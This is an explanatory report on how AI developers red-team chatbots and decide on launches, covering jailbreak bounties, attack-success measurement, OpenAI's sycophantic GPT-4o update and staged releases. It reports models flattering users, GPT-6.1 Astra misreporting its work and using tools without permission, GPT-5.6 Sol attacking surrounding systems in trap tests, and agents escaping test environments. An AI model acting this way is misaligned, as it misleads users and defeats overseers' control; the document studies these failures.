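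No participant got through all eight questions in the first five days of the public demonstration. Four did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

The two trials tested different versions of the system, so comparing them doesn't show that the public found what a selected group had missed. The version in the bounty was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A chatbot that refuses so often is too impractical to sell, and it is also harder to break. Anthropic then developed a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

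The demonstration also differed from real conditions. Its automatic grader let people improve an attack quickly, whereas a real attacker would have to find out whether the instructions worked. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but after a real launch it could investigate suspicious users and update the system. The 339 people are apparently those who passed the first question, so the number who tried was probably higher.

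Chance alone could also explain the different outcomes. One success among 339 people is a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, the bounty's 183 participants would have had about a 58% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. This calculation assumes that all participants were equally likely to succeed, which they were not, but the bounty's result was still weak evidence that none existed.

The demonstration also shows why a failure rate is the wrong measure here. Anyone who learned a universal jailbreak could have used it on all eight questions, yet one such jailbreak might barely change a failure rate calculated over more than 300,000 chats. Similarly, Anthropic's classifiers had cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but that did not rule out a method that worked nearly every time.

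Anthropic has since tested improved versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the usual detail. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
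| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. More than half a million failed or partly successful attempts had not shown that the system was safe from a more capable attacker.

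The final version did well in about 1,700 hours of testing, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. It is probably better than the previous generation, but the vulnerability counts are too small to prove it. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The real uncertainty is larger because many attempts came from the same people, and the questions, the rewards and the models behind the classifiers changed between tests.

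### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often summarise red-teaming as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Rates of 5% for one chatbot and 10% for another suggest that the first is safer only if both red teams measured comparable things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* draws an analogy with a medical trial, where nobody would choose between two treatments by comparing two-year survival on one with three-year survival on the other. Each team also has to measure accurately what it set out to measure.

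Reported success rates are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tries. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 100 tries. A team that tries it once per request will report a success rate of about 1%. A team that tries it 50 times per request and counts any success will report about 39%. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing them might think the second team had tested a far more dangerous chatbot, even though both teams tested the same one.

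Red teams also choose different requests. A team that asks mostly for rude jokes will probably succeed more often than one that asks for help with weapons. The chatbot's instructions or settings can change the result too.

A test's results also depend on how harm is judged. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many relied on an existing classifier or set of instructions to decide what was harmful.

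To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues had eight automatic judges assess exactly the same answers. For one type of attack on two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges even disagreed about which model was easier to attack:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
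| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many successful requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's moderation tool had no misinformation category and often flagged refusals as harmful, apparently because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the threshold used with a single judge. For one that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

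The human ratings came from one person, so they are not a perfect standard either. The judges agreed that another attack was far more effective than this one. A crude comparison can therefore reveal a large difference, but it can't establish a difference of a few percentage points.

To compare two versions of a chatbot, a developer should give equally skilled testers the same instructions, requests, time and number of tries on both. Wan and colleagues also suggest using more than one judge and checking whether the conclusion holds. Published rates from different companies are almost never measured under these conditions.

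### Estimating failures too rare to see

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeating a request raises the chance of a harmful answer. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. With one answer per request, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 answers per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% got at least one harmful answer.

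Taking 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut. They alter the numbers inside a copy of the model as it runs, which makes it much more likely to give harmful answers. They collect answers from this copy, then correct for how much less often the original would give them. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a case.

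The estimate is the average of h × P/Q over all the sampled answers, where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, P is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and Q is the unsafe copy's probability of giving it. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

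The method also showed how much the wording of a request matters. Another AI model reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is impractical to check by ordinary sampling, but the researchers confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimated risk produced harmful answers sooner. A developer that tests only one wording of a dangerous question may therefore badly underestimate the risk.

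The shortcut requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers do not. Angell and colleagues also relied on an AI judge and tested only single requests to models that do not reason at length before answering. Long conversations and AI agents would be harder to test.

Estimating the risk of one request doesn't show what will happen when the public sends millions of different ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how the risk of the riskiest requests in a test grew as the number of requests increased, then extended the pattern to numbers they had not tested. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down.

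To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests typically has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^6 chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 requests and about 3.4 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing a harmful answer, far higher than any request in the original test.

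Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in each test. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests.

Researchers tested a method for predicting the risk in a large set of requests from a small sample. They had an AI model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then compared predictions from small samples with the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release something dangerous.

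If a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is off by a factor of ten, the truth could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. That is accurate enough to identify which dangers need more work, but not to certify that a chatbot is safe. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

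The largest jump in these experiments was a thousandfold, the same as going from 10,000 test conversations to 10 million public ones. Jones and colleagues think the method would work at larger scales, but they lacked the resources to check. They also assumed that the public would send the same kinds of requests as the testers, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers. A developer can therefore use such a forecast to anticipate faults that more of the same use would reveal, but it may not account for a new jailbreak that spreads after the launch.

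## How test findings change a launch decision

Finding or predicting a fault makes a chatbot safer only if someone acts on it before release. Someone has to rate how serious the fault is, choose a fix, test whether it works, and then either accept the remaining risk or hold the chatbot back. OpenAI has launched one model after a rushed week of tests, released an update despite its testers' doubts, and shelved another model because of its test results.

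### From finding to sign-off

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Before a release, staff run automated evaluations. For each one, they set in advance a score that suggests a model may have become dangerous. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can decide whether the model has reached a danger threshold or ask for more evidence, such as red-teaming by experts.

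A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

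By then the company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, because an earlier assessment suggested that the model might reach this level. During the delay, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In a retest with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

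OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model stuck on a very hard task would attack the systems around it instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, although a model that recognised the trap would also have avoided it.

The model on its own still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests. OpenAI relied on other safeguards for these, including classifiers and stricter refusals for risky accounts. It also limited who could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

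OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also bars the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. For any model it deploys, the company must write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes could make that reasoning wrong. People can then check the written justification against what happens after the launch.

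The tests changed the timing of Astra's release, its safeguards and who could use its strongest abilities. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. What counts as sufficient is a judgment, and another company could see the same results and decide to delay its release.

### Missing thresholds and missing owners

A tester's report is easy to set aside if nobody has agreed in advance what result would stop a launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had set thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's thresholds cover only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The risk that a chatbot will give bad advice to lonely people probably meets few of these conditions,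 however many people it affects.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival had done this, announce the change publicly, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and still keep stronger protections than the rival. Even so, one company's careless launch could give another a reason to lower its standards.

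Rules can go out of date too. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own. It was preparing a new version, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical.

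A finding also needs a person whose job is to follow it until somebody fixes the fault or formally accepts it. Apparently nobody had that job for Deepa Gupta's complaint about Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. At OpenAI, the preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but it matters who now has the job of following up worrying results.

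### The squeezed tests of May 2024

A fixed launch date can leave no time to act on a test finding. Some OpenAI employees anonymously told the Washington Post that they thought this was a danger with GPT-4o, which the company launched in May 2024. The Sun Journal reprinted the report.

OpenAI had recently created its preparedness tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use them. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. According to the employees, leaders had set the launch date and safety staff felt pressure to hurry. The company had invited employees to a launch party before this testing began.

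The testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints. Outside red-teamers had been testing GPT-4o since March, but the new tests were the ones meant to show whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Held also said that OpenAI had delayed some multimedia features for more safety work and promised to allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that one week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing was "squeezed". The team later resolved not to do it that way again.

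Both sides therefore agree that testing lasted a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The critics objected that the company had planned the launch as if it already knew the test results. They did not claim that the tests had found a serious danger, and they had expected the model to pass.

The preparedness team had tried to reduce the problem by holding practice runs in the weeks before and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it also agreed with company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

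The fallback was a good idea because it let testers reject the new version without cancelling the launch. It would not have helped with a fault that took longer than a week to find or one that needed careful interpretation. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, said the company had repeatedly rushed safety work to meet shipping dates. Both remarks fit the employees' account, though they don't prove that the GPT-4o tests were inadequate.

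### The flattering update of April 2025

A year later, OpenAI updated the same model and had a different problem. The testing was not obviously rushed, and most results were good.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed such updates. Staff evaluated the model's personality and skills such as mathematics and coding, and checked for dangerous answers. Experienced employees talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version so the company could compare it with the old one.

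| Check | Result for the April 2025 update |
|---|---|
| Evaluations with fixed inputs | Generally good |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly concerned with malicious users, and with answers on subjects such as suicide and health |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the launch process |

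Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Some of its researchers were also working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. None of the hands-on testers explicitly reported sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's testers had vague concerns about an update that had scored well, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well.

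OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults.

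OpenAI corrected GPT‑4o's sycophancy within about five days of starting the update that caused it. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode. Restoring the old version could not undo a decision, such as quitting a job, that someone had made that weekend with the chatbot's encouragement.

### Why approval ratings favoured flattery

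OpenAI trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, using reward signals that scored, for example, whether its answers were correct, safe or helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Thumbs-down ratings are useful because they often mean something went wrong, but people usually rate an answer immediately. Someone who asks about a weak business plan may enjoy the praise right away and not lose money until months later. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time.

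Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer about a business plan 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. With these invented numbers, the flattering answer comes out ahead once the ratings count for more than a third of the total.

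OpenAI thinks something similar happened, although ratings were not the only cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

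The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery. It measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the product. OpenAI had both trained and judged the update partly on users' approval, so a flattering model was likely to do well.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong decision. The choice may have been harder at the time, because testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine. But instead of either launching or cancelling, the company could have asked the uneasy testers for examples, written a small evaluation based on them and waited a few days for the result.

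### What OpenAI changed in its launch rules

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used evaluations of invented facts and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking a launch based on testers' judgments or indirect measurements, even when A/B test results look good.

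The company made several more practical changes:

- It began adding evaluations of sycophancy to the launch process.
- It planned an extra "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users could try the model and comment before the release.
- It gave more weight to hands-on testing and began improving its evaluations and A/B tests.
- It promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected people to notice little difference.

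OpenAI's new rule that testers' objections can block a launch addresses the actual mistake, because a better test for flattery would not help with the next unfamiliar fault. But the rule is hard to enforce. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or how strongly, so a manager can still decide that a particular doubt is too small to matter. People outside the company would normally learn about a bad decision only after the launch.

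The GPT-4o update would probably have been outside the Preparedness Framework even if somebody had recognised the sycophancy. The framework covers small updates only when a model's abilities increase unexpectedly, and this update mainly changed how the model responded to users. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a launch that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test findings. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and the model did badly in tests of alignment, meaning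 how well it does what people would want.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Part of the problem was that the model had become more persistent. Persistence helps an agent finish a long job, but it can also lead the agent to ignore a restriction. OpenAI had learned this earlier in the year, when it paused internal access to its long-running model.

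In 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to good results with users than to a few testers' doubts about GPT-4o. This time, poor alignment results outweighed clear improvements in ability. OpenAI's launch rules seem to have become stricter, since it had mostly just tracked problems of this kind before the sycophancy episode. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, describes an alignment evaluation that can block even the company's own employees from using a model.

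The circumstances may have made the decision easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It announced the GPT-6.1 decision eight days later, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A model that exceeded its permissions would have been especially embarrassing then. The test results are still real, but a single decision made under so much scrutiny is limited evidence of what the company would do under less.

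The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI shifted to improving the safety of future models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that can offer a better model a month or two later loses much less by declining to launch a model than one with nothing else to sell.

OpenAI has since said that models must pass a safety review before they move from research to employees and again before they move from employees to the public. The company now requires stronger evidence, which slows releases, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before a public release, staff also examine the alerts that monitoring produced while employees used the model, so findings from internal use are regularly considered in the launch decision.

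OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the GPT-6.1 decision became public, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are harder to make for AI models, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly.

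### Who can say no

Several people inside a company can object to a launch, but few of them can stop it.

| Who | Power over a launch | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Can fix, delay or withdraw its own product | Usually wants the product to ship |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards | Cannot block a release |
| OpenAI's chief executive or delegate | Makes the final decision | Also responsible for the company's commercial success |
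| OpenAI's board | Can reverse the decision | Depends heavily on what leaders report |
| European Commission | Can restrict a model's access to the EU market | Does not approve each release in advance |
| US government | Can ask to examine a model before release | Developers can refuse |

A product team knows the chatbot well and can often fix it quickly. But the team has also worked towards the launch for months, so it may underestimate a fault that would cause a long delay.

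An internal safety board is further from the product, but it is still part of the company. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and choose the chair. The group has to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Leaders can also decide without it, and the framework says the group cannot "filibuster". Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from an internal board.

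OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a launch decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leaders. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, which makes it harder for leaders to ignore a warning quietly. But a board that meets only occasionally is unlikely to learn that testers had doubts about the tone of a routine update.

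Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the Washington Post in 2024 that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were following their own policies. Published frameworks have become more detailed since then, but outsiders still have to trust the company about most launches, although a government can check for itself if the law gives it access.

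### What the law allows

The European Union has the strongest powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

A developer has to assess and reduce the most serious risks itself, but does not need the European Commission's approval for each release. OpenAI documents this work in a report on each model the rules cover, and considers every six months whether the report for its most capable models needs an update. It also has to revise a report if it has good reason to think its original case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for complying with the EU's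 code of practice for these models.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, produce a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. The public and the authorities can then compare a company's behaviour with its written promises, but the company does not need the state's permission to launch.

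In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI's own list of misbehaviour had 19 entries in mid-October, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards, so a judge could eventually impose conditions that OpenAI's own reviewers did not.

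The US federal government has no general power to approve chatbots before release. Developers choose whether to let it examine unreleased models, but it has used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to one model.

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

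Even a strong veto would probably not block a release over a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI's framework for complying with the EU and California rules concentrates on risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, but mainly organised campaigns to influence the public, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than evaluations before it. For less severe faults, the company will usually still make the decision, and a tester who thinks a chatbot seems slightly off will have to convince a colleague.

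## Releasing in stages

A developer with doubts about a chatbot can also give it to a few people first, or release a weaker version, and decide later whether to go further. This limits how many people a fault can hurt while the developer is still learning. How much the developer learns depends on who gets the chatbot, what they can do with it and how closely someone watches for faults.

### What a developer can stage

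A developer can widen a release along at least five lines:

- **Model size.** OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest.
- **Number of users.** A developer can admit people from a waiting list, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2, or switch on a new model for 1% of its existing users.
- **Kind of user.** Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, because the model was very good at hacking.
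- **Features.** OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features for more safety work after it had launched the rest.
- **Usage limits.** A cap on requests makes spam more expensive, and a cap on the length of a chat prevents faults that appear only in long ones.

Companies sometimes stage a release to manage demand rather than for safety. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra, because it expected more demand than its computers could handle. A rollout like this may still reveal faults, though it isn't designed to.

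A stage meant to improve safety also needs some possible result that would stop the next stage, or staging only slows the launch. In August 2019, OpenAI said that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the third GPT-2 model could change its plan to release the fourth.

### GPT-2's four sizes

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for propaganda or spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that releasing progressively larger versions gave the company time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

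| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else happened at this step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 but kept the training data |
| May | 355 million | It released sample texts from larger models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Four research organisations were studying this model and the unreleased largest one |
| November | 1.5 billion | It released the largest model and a better detector |

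Between stages, OpenAI and its partners looked at whether people believed the model's text, whether software could recognise that text, how extremists might adapt the model and whether anyone was misusing it.

Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger GPT-2 models at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. A weakness in this reasoning is that small increases can add up to a large one. The total increase from the 355-million-parameter model, the smallest of the three, was 0.84, more than four times the final increase.

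Other findings were less reassuring. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work, but its November detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text.

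OpenAI released the model anyway, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This was fairly weak evidence, because anyone could run the published models on their own computer, where OpenAI could not see what they did. The company acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

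Withholding the largest model was also becoming less useful. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. CSET reports that Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI. Nobody had publicly released a full-size model by then, and some other organisations had adopted staged releases. But larger models came out in the autumn. OpenAI said it was completing its plan partly to give other developers an example of the whole process.

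Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### GPT-3's waiting list

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, to more users at each stage. In June 2020 it began letting selected developers and researchers send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the company could review what people planned to build, limit how much they used the model and end their access.

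OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. The company had not foreseen some of this misuse, and some was much more common than it had expected.

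OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because past propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long, misleading articles. When it tried longer answers with a small number of early customers, it found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading material might be the greater risk.

This is good evidence for staging, since a red team with the same expectations would probably have concentrated on long articles too. It's harder to judge how well OpenAI handled what it found. The company admitted it had been slower to stop some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. The figure of "hundreds" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people used GPT-3 or how many abusers went unnoticed.

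OpenAI ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. That is a sensible condition for expanding access, though OpenAI did not give a measurable threshold.

### Solaiman's scale of release options

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, put these choices on a single scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists six levels of access, based on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

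| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app on the developer's computers | ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Programming access, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model itself, but not everything used to make it | Meta's OPT-175B |
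| Fully open | The model, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, built by more than 1,000 researchers |

Outsiders can study a system more thoroughly when its release is more open, but the developer has less control over misuse. Staged release fits a little awkwardly on this scale of openness because it is a way of moving between the other levels. GPT-2, for example, began mostly closed and ended up downloadable.

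A stage can also end before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own computers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Even without a leak, approved users can share passwords or screens. Solaiman still thinks restricted access is worthwhile because it makes sharing harder, but a developer should not assume that only approved users are using the model.

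Restricting access also gives the developer power over who benefits and who can criticise. Solaiman found that large companies had mostly moved towards closed releases since GPT-2. This shift may reflect real risks, but it also keeps control of the technology with a few firms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose the early users. Independent auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access, and the board could pick people who would use the model in ways the developer would not have thought of.

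### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's releases in 2026 combined several kinds of staging. Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks without help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. Employees got an early version on 24 February.

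On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations for defensive security work and had no plans for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic restricted the release so that defenders could repair software before attackers got similar models, though its own safety policy did not require this. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

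Some people outside the group also got access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on documents and an anonymous source, that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement and then used it regularly.

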